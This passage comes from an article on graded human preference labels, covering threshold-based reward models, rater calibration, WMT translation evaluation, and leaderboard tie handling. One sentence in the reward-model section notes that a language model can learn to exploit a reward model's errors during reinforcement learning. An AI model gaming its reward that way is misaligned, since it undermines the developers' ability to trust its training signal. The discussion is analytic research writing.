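| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% |
| B better | −3 to −1.5 | 5.8% |
| B significantly better | below −3 | 1.8% |

The loss is the negative log of the probability of the label the rater gave. For "A significantly better", it is 2.127, the same as with a margin of 3. The top interval has no upper end, so the formula reduces to the margin loss, with a margin the model has learned. The inner labels work more like soft labels. They pull the difference toward the midpoints of their intervals, which are 2.25 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

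This partly solves the problem of the spelling error and the dangerous medical advice. If raters mark the first difference as "slightly better" and the second as "significantly better", the threshold model keeps the first reward gap small and places the second above the top threshold. The top label gives little information about how far above, though, and the model treats "slightly better" as meaning the same for every prompt.

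The model also needs something to limit the scale of its scores and thresholds. If every score and threshold in the example is multiplied by ten, the difference in scores becomes 10 and the interval for "slightly better" runs from 5 to 15. The chance of that label rises from 24.5% to 98.7%, although the order of the answers and the predicted labels haven't changed. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training pair in the correct interval, it can always lower the loss by scaling up its scores and thresholds, so no solution is best. In their experiments, the scores and thresholds did keep growing.

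Regularization prevents this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. Because scores and thresholds grow together, the penalty limits both. The distances between labels therefore depend on both the raters and the strength of the penalty, which the developer chooses.

### How well the threshold model works

Afsharrad and colleagues tested the method with three small language models from 2023 and 2024, on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. They used RewardBench and RM-Bench, a similar benchmark that also tests whether style misleads a reward model. Together these make 12 settings, with one training run per method in each. The average scores are:

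| Method | Average over 12 settings |
|---|---|
| Thresholds, mirrored around zero | 71.1% |
| Weighted loss | 69.4% |
| Margin loss | 69.1% |
| Thresholds, with a penalty for each one on the wrong side | 68.0% |
| Thresholds, not mirrored | 67.6% |
| Soft labels | 66.8% |

The mirrored version beat all three older methods in seven of the 12 settings. Compared with the best older method in each setting, it scored between 3.9 points lower and 4.1 points higher, and averaged only 0.2 points higher. On these figures, a developer who has to pick one method in advance would still do best with mirrored thresholds.

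However, the results probably vary a lot between runs. The mirrored and unmirrored versions use the same loss and differ by only three learned parameters out of billions, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the 3.5-point gap between them. In a test with deliberately damaged labels, the RewardBench score rose from 80.8% to 84.6% when the share of damaged labels went from 75% to 100%, which is hard to explain except by chance. Repeated runs could show how much of the two-point advantage is real.

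Afsharrad and colleagues compared the method with the plain loss in only one setting. On RewardBench, the plain model made 433 errors and the threshold model made 282. When the plain model was wrong, it scored the worse answer 3.8 points higher on average, compared with 0.5 points for the threshold model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these gaps give the right answer a 2% and a 38% chance of being preferred, respectively. Less confident errors would be useful in reinforcement learning, where a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. But the penalty on thresholds holds down all scores, right or wrong. A developer might get some of the same benefit by dividing the plain model's scores by a constant, which the researchers didn't try.

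The threshold model can also predict the label itself. On HelpSteer3 validation data, it predicted the exact label about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. About 55% of pairs in Wang and colleagues' data have an average label of zero or a slight preference in one direction, so a model that always predicted "about equal" would come within one level that often. The 72.5% is a moderate improvement over that baseline.

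Afsharrad and colleagues trained ordinary reward models with the three older methods and added the thresholds afterwards. The best of these models came within one level on only 48.7% of the HelpSteer2 test pairs, and they conclude that the scores and thresholds have to be learned together. But always predicting "about equal" would do better than that, which suggests a problem with the comparison. They fitted the thresholds to the training pairs, where a reward model usually separates the answers more widely than on new pairs. Thresholds fitted to held-out pairs might do much better.

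### Whether learned thresholds calibrate the labels

Learned thresholds adjust to habits that all raters share. If everyone started writing "significantly better" where they used to write "better", the threshold between the two labels would move down and the scores could stay the same. But the thresholds are the same for everyone, so they fit the average rater.

Suppose rater 1 uses "significantly better" for perceived differences above 2, and rater 2 only for those above 4. When the true difference is 3, rater 1 gives this label 73% of the time and rater 2 gives it 27% of the time. If they label equally many pairs, the overall rate is 50%. A model with a shared threshold of 3 also predicts 50%, so it is well calibrated on the pooled labels, but it underestimates how often rater 1 gives the label and overestimates how often rater 2 does.

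This may do little harm if each rater gets a random mix of prompts. But if rater 1 judges mostly tax explanations and rater 2 mostly poems, the model will learn that good tax explanations win by more than good poems do. WMT's organizers had the same problem when raters received batches of unequal quality.

Afsharrad and colleagues found that performance hardly changed when they moved labels one level up or down with equal probability. This shows that their method tolerates random errors that cancel out on average. They argue from this result that learned thresholds absorb systematic biases, but the test does not show how the method handles individual raters' habits. A rater who tends to exaggerate, for example, would move every label away from the middle.

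A reward model can also fit unstable labels well. If a rater calls the same pair "significantly better" on one day and "slightly better" on the next, the model can learn a reward difference in between and predict both labels about as often as they occur. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that developers decide how much inconsistency to accept based on its consequences for training. By that standard, this rater is inconsistent even though the winner never changes, because soft labels of 0.95 and 0.75 correspond to target reward differences of 2.94 and 1.10.

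Instability can also change the unit of the scores. Because the model fixes the size of random errors, halving all its scores and thresholds could give the best fit if raters wavered twice as much, though the penalty would complicate this. A threshold of 3 may therefore not mean the same thing in two datasets.

### Thresholds for each rater

The natural next step is to let each rater stretch the thresholds:

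P(label at or below a threshold) = F(c × threshold − d)

Here c is above 1 for people who rarely use strong labels. With a shared threshold of 3, setting c to 2/3 and 4/3 reproduces the two raters in the example.

Recent work has come close to this. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a many-facet Rasch model to ratings that people and language models gave to summaries. In this model, the chance that a summary gets the higher of two adjacent grades depends on its quality, the rater's severity, the criterion and a threshold that all raters share. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a similar model for ranking AI systems, and warns that more data can't correct the error of treating unevenly spaced grades as equally spaced.

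These models suit ratings of single answers. On a comparison scale from "B much better" to "A much better", a severity term moves all the thresholds in the same direction, which would describe a rater who favors one position on the screen but not one who avoids strong labels in both directions. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), on expert judgments in mental health care, uses a Bradley-Terry model that gives each annotator a slope as well as an offset, but it has no thresholds between grades.

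Giving each rater a stretch also wouldn't fix a badly designed scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fits a Rasch model to language models used as raters and finds that some scales have thresholds that are out of order, even though the raters agree closely. Merging neighboring grades may fix this. Thresholds can't get out of order in Afsharrad and colleagues' model, so a developer using it would have to look for labels with very narrow intervals instead.

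Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for individual raters after training, without changing the reward model. Each person gets a slope and an offset that convert the model's reward into that person's score:

predicted score = slope × reward + offset

A few ratings give only a rough estimate of a person's slope, so Raj moves it toward the average slope. The person's own estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of true slopes between people and V is the sampling variance of the estimate. The average slope gets the remaining weight. If τ² is 1, V is 3 and the average slope is 1, an estimated slope of 2 becomes 1.25. The same calculation applies to the offset.

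Raj tested this on 1,394 people who had scored AI answers from 0 to 100 in the PRISM dataset:

| Conversion from reward to score | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 25.5 |
| Separate for each person | 23.7 |
| Separate, then moved toward the average | 23.3 |

The last method reduces the error by 8.6%, but it needs at least five ratings per person and made predictions worse for about 28% of people. As long as the slope is positive, the correction can't change which of two answers scores higher, so the model picked the preferred answer 68.3% of the time with or without it.

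The gain would probably be smaller for preference labels. Correcting only the offset reduced the error by 7.5%, and correcting only the slope reduced it by 0.7%. The offset cancels out when one person compares two answers, so only the slope is left to correct. On MultiPref's preference labels, Raj's formula predicted an improvement of 18.0%, but the actual improvement was 0.5%. Raj attributes the shortfall to the labels being ordinal, which violates the method's statistical assumptions.

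A slope can also reflect a rater's preferences. If the reward model gives long answers higher rewards and a rater doesn't care about length, that rater's scores will rise only weakly with the reward, as they would for someone who uses little of the scale. Raj finds that the differences in slope on PRISM come mostly from differences in people's values, not from noise in their ratings. One person's slope was slightly negative, which habits of scale use can't explain.

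The developer could separate how raters use the scale from what they prefer by having every rater label the same reference pairs, chosen because people agree on both the winner and the strength of the preference. If a rater picks the usual winners but rarely writes "significantly better", their thresholds probably need a larger stretch. Stretching the thresholds wouldn't account for a rater who picks different winners, because that rater has different preferences.

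## Comparing AI systems with graded ratings

Developers use graded judgments to compare finished systems as well as to train them. Machine translation has the longest record of this, because people have judged the systems at WMT since 2006. The organizers have changed the task several times:

| Years | What raters did |
|---|---|
| 2006 and 2007 | Scored each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, which is how much of the meaning it keeps |
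| 2008 to 2016 | Ranked five translations of the same sentence |
| 2017 to 2023 | Rated each translation from 0 to 100, mainly for adequacy |
| 2024 and 2025 | Marked major and minor errors, then rated the translation from 0 to 100 |
| 2026 | Did the same with several translations side by side |

### From rankings to scores out of 100

In 2007, the WMT organizers compared several ways of asking raters to judge translations. Raters agreed more with each other and with their own earlier answers when they ranked translations than when they scored fluency and adequacy. Ranking became the official method a year later. It also produced a lot of data, because a rater who ranks five translations makes ten pairwise comparisons (WMT, 2016). The organizers turned these comparisons into scores with TrueSkill, a statistical model from online gaming that is similar to the Bradley-Terry model.

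A ranking of five translations doesn't show whether the best one is any good. The comparisons also weren't very reliable. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) reported low agreement when the same judge compared the same pair of translations twice.

In 2016, WMT collected both rankings and ratings from 0 to 100. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, gave two reasons for using only ratings from then on. The two methods gave highly correlated results, and rating took less time. Ranking took about eight hours of work per system, while 500 ratings took about two and a half. WMT's organizers converted each rater's scores to z-scores before averaging them.

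Many of the raters were anonymous crowd workers, so the organizers added a check for carelessness. They included damaged copies of some translations, with a few words replaced by words from elsewhere, and discarded the scores of anyone who didn't rate the damaged copies clearly lower than the originals. This check doesn't catch raters who read carefully but can't tell that a fluent translation is wrong. Knowles and Lo found that the damaged copies can also lower the scores of the sentences after them.

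By 2025, the organizers considered such checks too expensive and unreliable, so they instead had every rater complete one identical task, which works like a set of reference items. The correlation between raters on this task ranged from 0.17 for translation into Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. For Chinese it was only 0.23, although the raters were professional translators or linguists.

### What changed when experts marked errors

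In 2018, researchers claimed that their system translated Chinese news as well as professional translators did, because raters' scores for the two didn't differ significantly. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) examines three weaknesses of such comparisons: the choice of raters, the lack of context around each sentence, and the quality of the human translations.

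In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters. They had professional translators re-examine WMT's 2020 entries with whole documents in view and mark up to five errors in each passage. A major error added 5 points to a passage's score, a minor error added 1, and a minor punctuation error added only 0.1. A passage too garbled to analyze scored 25. A translation with a wrong deadline (major) and two awkward phrases (minor) would score 7, and a perfect one would score 0.

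The researchers also collected plain ratings from 0 to 6, once from crowd workers and once from other professional translators. These are the resulting ranks for translation from Chinese into English:

| Entry | Crowd, 0 to 100 (WMT) | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| WeChat | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
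| Tencent | 4 | 5 | 4 (tied) | 4 |
| OPPO | 7 | 3 | 4 (tied) | 5 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

(The table leaves out a second human translation that WMT's crowd didn't rate.)

The human translation ranked last with WMT's crowd and first by the error marks. The rest of the ranking changed less. Among the eight machines, the two methods agreed on the order of 18 of the 28 possible pairs, while random rankings would agree on 14 on average. Similarly, in the other direction tested, from English into German, one human translation, a deliberately free paraphrase, came tenth of ten in WMT's z-scores and third in the error marks. Freitag and colleagues think that less expert raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

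The table suggests that the choice of raters mattered more than whether they marked errors, although people often cite this study as evidence for marking errors. Professionals who gave plain ratings from 0 to 6 produced almost the same ranking as professionals who marked errors, while crowd workers using the same scale produced a very different one. The comparison is imperfect because the professionals gave three ratings per passage and the crowd workers only one, and WMT's crowd compared each output with a human translation instead of the Chinese original.

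Freitag and colleagues argue that error marks become necessary when systems are close in quality. Their example is DiDi and Tencent, which are 0.04 points apart in the professionals' plain ratings and much further apart in error points. But the two scales have different units, so the raw gaps can't be compared directly. As a share of the distance between the best and worst entries, the gap is 9% in the ratings and 12% in the error points, so error marks separate these two systems only slightly better.

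The format matters more for single passages. The professionals' ratings and error points correlated at only about 0.5 for these, because differences in a single passage's score don't average out as they do over a whole test set. Raters who marked errors also still differed in severity. The strictest of the six Chinese–English raters gave 6.27 error points per passage and the most lenient gave 3.50, although all six had judged similar amounts of work from every system.

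### Fluency once machines write fluently

Fluency is the quality closest to acceptability, since a rater can judge it without looking at the original. WMT stopped scoring it separately after 2007 and brought it back in 2016 as an optional tiebreaker. When the organizers adopted ratings from 0 to 100, they concentrated on adequacy, partly because fluency ratings had correlated highly with adequacy ratings.

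That correlation makes sense for weak systems, whose garbled sentences are both ungrammatical and hard to connect to the original, but we can infer little from it about strong ones. Suppose a German letter sets 31 May as the application deadline, and the translation is "You may apply from 31 May." This is at level A as an English sentence, but it would cause the reader to miss the deadline.

Freitag and colleagues' data show how far machines had come by 2020. The table gives average error points per passage:

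| | Human translators | Machines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, fluency | 0.15 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| English to German, accuracy | 0.46 | 1.49 | 3.3 |
| Chinese to English, fluency | 0.54 | 0.59 | 1.1 |
| Chinese to English, accuracy | 2.44 | 3.75 | 1.5 |

In English, the machines were nearly as fluent as the human translators but made clearly more errors of meaning. Fluency errors accounted for only 11 to 13% of the machines' error points. That share is low partly because of the weights, since most fluency errors were minor and many concerned punctuation. But the same weights applied to the human translations, so they don't explain why the machines were closer to people in fluency than in accuracy.

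Of the seven German machine translation systems, eTranslation was the most fluent but ranked fourth for accuracy. A developer who chose a system by how natural it sounded would have picked it over three systems that were more accurate.

Raters may also disagree more about fluency once the remaining errors are subtle. In Chinese-to-English translation, the strictest rater on fluency gave 3.4 times as many penalty points for it as the most lenient, while the ratio for accuracy was 1.8. But the German raters varied about equally on both.

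Machines have since caught up on accuracy too, and *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that they now beat the human reference translation. It also found that different rating protocols rank the same systems differently, which it attributes to combining several qualities in a single score. Its own protocol separated all eight systems it compared, while WMT's scores separated them into only four groups. Finer separation is useful only if the order is right, which the separation itself can't establish. *FiRE* (2026) notes that no previous benchmark had people directly compare modern translations on faithfulness, fluency and style separately.

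WMT's raters now also have to check whether a translation follows instructions. WMT (2026) announced that systems might have to use a formal voice, follow a glossary, keep a file format valid, or reproduce a writer's expressive spelling and punctuation, such as "yuhuuuuuu" and "WHAT?!?!". Ignoring an instruction counts as an error. A translation can therefore be wrong because it smooths out the writer's style, and a rater can't detect that error from how the translation sounds.

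### Several translations on one screen

Freitag and colleagues' method of marking errors is slow. In 2024, WMT switched to a cheaper version called Error Span Annotation (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2024). Raters highlight errors and mark each one as major or minor, without classifying it by type. They then give a score from 0 to 100 with the highlighted errors still visible.

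With this method, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs in 2025, while human translations did so in only six of 15. The contest also exposed a problem with the automatic scores that the organizers had used to choose systems for human judging. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for nearly every language pair but did worse with human raters, possibly because its developers had used similar scores to train it.

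For its October 2026 contest, WMT therefore planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones. To limit the cost, raters would see weaker systems less often as results came in. Raters would also see several translations of the same document together, a method called contrastive Error Span Annotation.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested the method on English–Japanese translations from the 2025 contest. Professional translators judged ten sets of translations, one of them human, with one to four on the screen at a time:

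| Translations shown together | Time per passage | Difference between two raters | Difference between one rater's two scores | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations at once, which took 31% less time and increased agreement between raters. It didn't make individual raters more consistent with themselves. Raters marked fewer errors when they saw more than one translation, although the researchers had expected an error in one to help raters notice errors in the others. The raters may have been working faster, or may have stopped marking small flaws that all the translations shared.

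Raters can compare translations, but they give each one an absolute score, and the instructions describe what the scores mean. A score of 85 or above means the translation needs little or no proofreading, and a score of 20 or below means it is unusable. In a smaller test where raters saw one translation at a time, these descriptions and a clearer interface reduced the average difference between raters from 15.9 to 13.4 points.

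The scores still depend on what else is on the screen. All ten sets of translations scored 1.6 to 6.5 points higher when raters saw three at once than when they saw one. The human translation ranked fifth when shown alone and third when shown with two others, though it had ranked first in the official 2025 results for the same language pair. A stronger translation on the same screen also had a very small but consistent effect on the scores of the others. This could matter in WMT's new design, because raters will see translations from strong systems together more and more often.

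### Ties and "both bad"

Outside translation, most public rankings of AI systems rely on comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, a user reads two anonymous answers and votes for one of them, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The scoring code published by the site's operators counts either of the last two options as half a win for each model.

Suppose 100 people compare models A and B:

| Vote | Number |
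|---|---|
| A is better | 50 |
| B is better | 20 |
| Tie | 10 |
| Both are bad | 20 |

If each of the 30 undecided votes counts as half a win, A gets 65 points out of 100. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a gap of log(65/35), or 0.62. If the operators dropped the undecided votes instead, A would have 50 wins out of 70 and the gap would grow to 0.92. A threshold model like that of Afsharrad and colleagues would avoid this choice by giving ties their own interval.

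Neither approach makes proper use of "both are bad". If those 20 people had voted for an ordinary tie because both answers were excellent, the gap would still be 0.62. Users who vote "both are bad" are judging how good the answers are, rather than how they compare with each other. A leaderboard could use these votes to estimate a cutoff below which users call an answer bad. This would also give the scores a fixed point, which Bradley-Terry scores otherwise lack. The cutoff would vary between users and between easy and hard prompts, so the operators would have to estimate that variation too.

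Absolute ratings can show differences that a ranking hides. In WMT's 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first for translation into both Serbian and Maasai. Its average score was 94.2 for Serbian and 9.8 for Maasai. However, the human translation into Maasai scored only 9.6, and the four Maasai raters agreed very little with one another. The translations may have been terrible, or the raters may have been extremely severe. Distinguishing between these explanations would require reference items of known quality.

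### Winning more often with a lower average

Absolute ratings can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems translate five documents, and a rater scores them on WMT's new scale:

| Document | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 85 |
| 2 | 90 | 85 |
| 3 | 90 | 85 |
| 4 | 90 | 85 |
| 5 | 20 | 85 |
| Average | 76 | 85 |

System A wins four of five comparisons, so a leaderboard based on votes would rank it first. But System B's average rating is nine points higher because A's translation of the last document is unusable, which a plain choice between the two translations does not record.

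Grades of preference strength might not put B ahead either, since the top grade limits how much its one large win can count.

The average may also be the wrong measure, because it treats the step from 20 to 85 as worth 13 steps from 85 to 90, which is reasonable only if the scores are cardinal. Someone who will proofread every translation anyway may prefer A. WMT's descriptions help compare these steps, since 85 and 90 both mean a text needs little or no proofreading, while 20 means someone has to translate it again.

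### Whether the two methods rank systems alike

For human raters, the two methods usually agree when systems differ clearly. Graham found this for rankings and ratings in 2016. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, scoring translations one at a time and three at a time put 41 of the 45 pairs of entries in the same order. This is a weaker test of whether the methods agree, because raters gave scores in both conditions and never voted.

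Systems that are similar in quality are harder to compare. With Bansal and colleagues' two reward models, for example, the format affected which one looked better. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) compared three formats for evaluating translations: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two. Zouhar and colleagues say that marking errors side by side improves the annotations, but doubt that it would scale to more than two documents.

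Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability*, checked ratings of individual news summaries against direct comparisons between them. Three people had rated each summary from 1 to 5. When two summaries' average ratings differed by a full point, such as 1 and 2, new comparisons confirmed the order 88% of the time. When the averages were 1 and 1.33, meaning only one of the three people had given a higher rating, the comparisons confirmed the order only 42% of the time. Small differences between averages of three ratings are a poor basis for ranking two outputs. A leaderboard averages many more judgments, so its small differences can be more reliable.

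Hu, Gao and colleagues also tested seven language models as judges of these summaries, and found that the best model depended on the task. Gemma-2-27B was best at giving the better of two summaries the higher score, which it did 84.2% of the time, but it came only fifth at matching people's ratings. GPT-4 Turbo was best at matching the ratings and third at ordering summaries, with 83.9%, a difference too small to mean much. All seven models were much better at ordering summaries than at rating them. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best result was 0.68 for ordering and 0.34 for rating. A developer can therefore trust such a judge more to rank two systems than to rate one of them.

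Direct comparison seems to help models as well. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models choose the best of several drafts of a translation. Comparing every draft with every other one gave a very clear improvement over scoring each draft separately. This only tested picking drafts, though, and a method that finds the best draft for each passage may still not show how good that draft is.

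A model's ranking of systems can also differ from people's for reasons unrelated to the format. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a model judge that ranked the 2026 entries without access to human scores. Machine translations corrected by people had an average rank of 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may be more polished, or the model may penalize translations that depart from the original's structure, as WMT's less expert raters seem to have done with the paraphrase in 2020.
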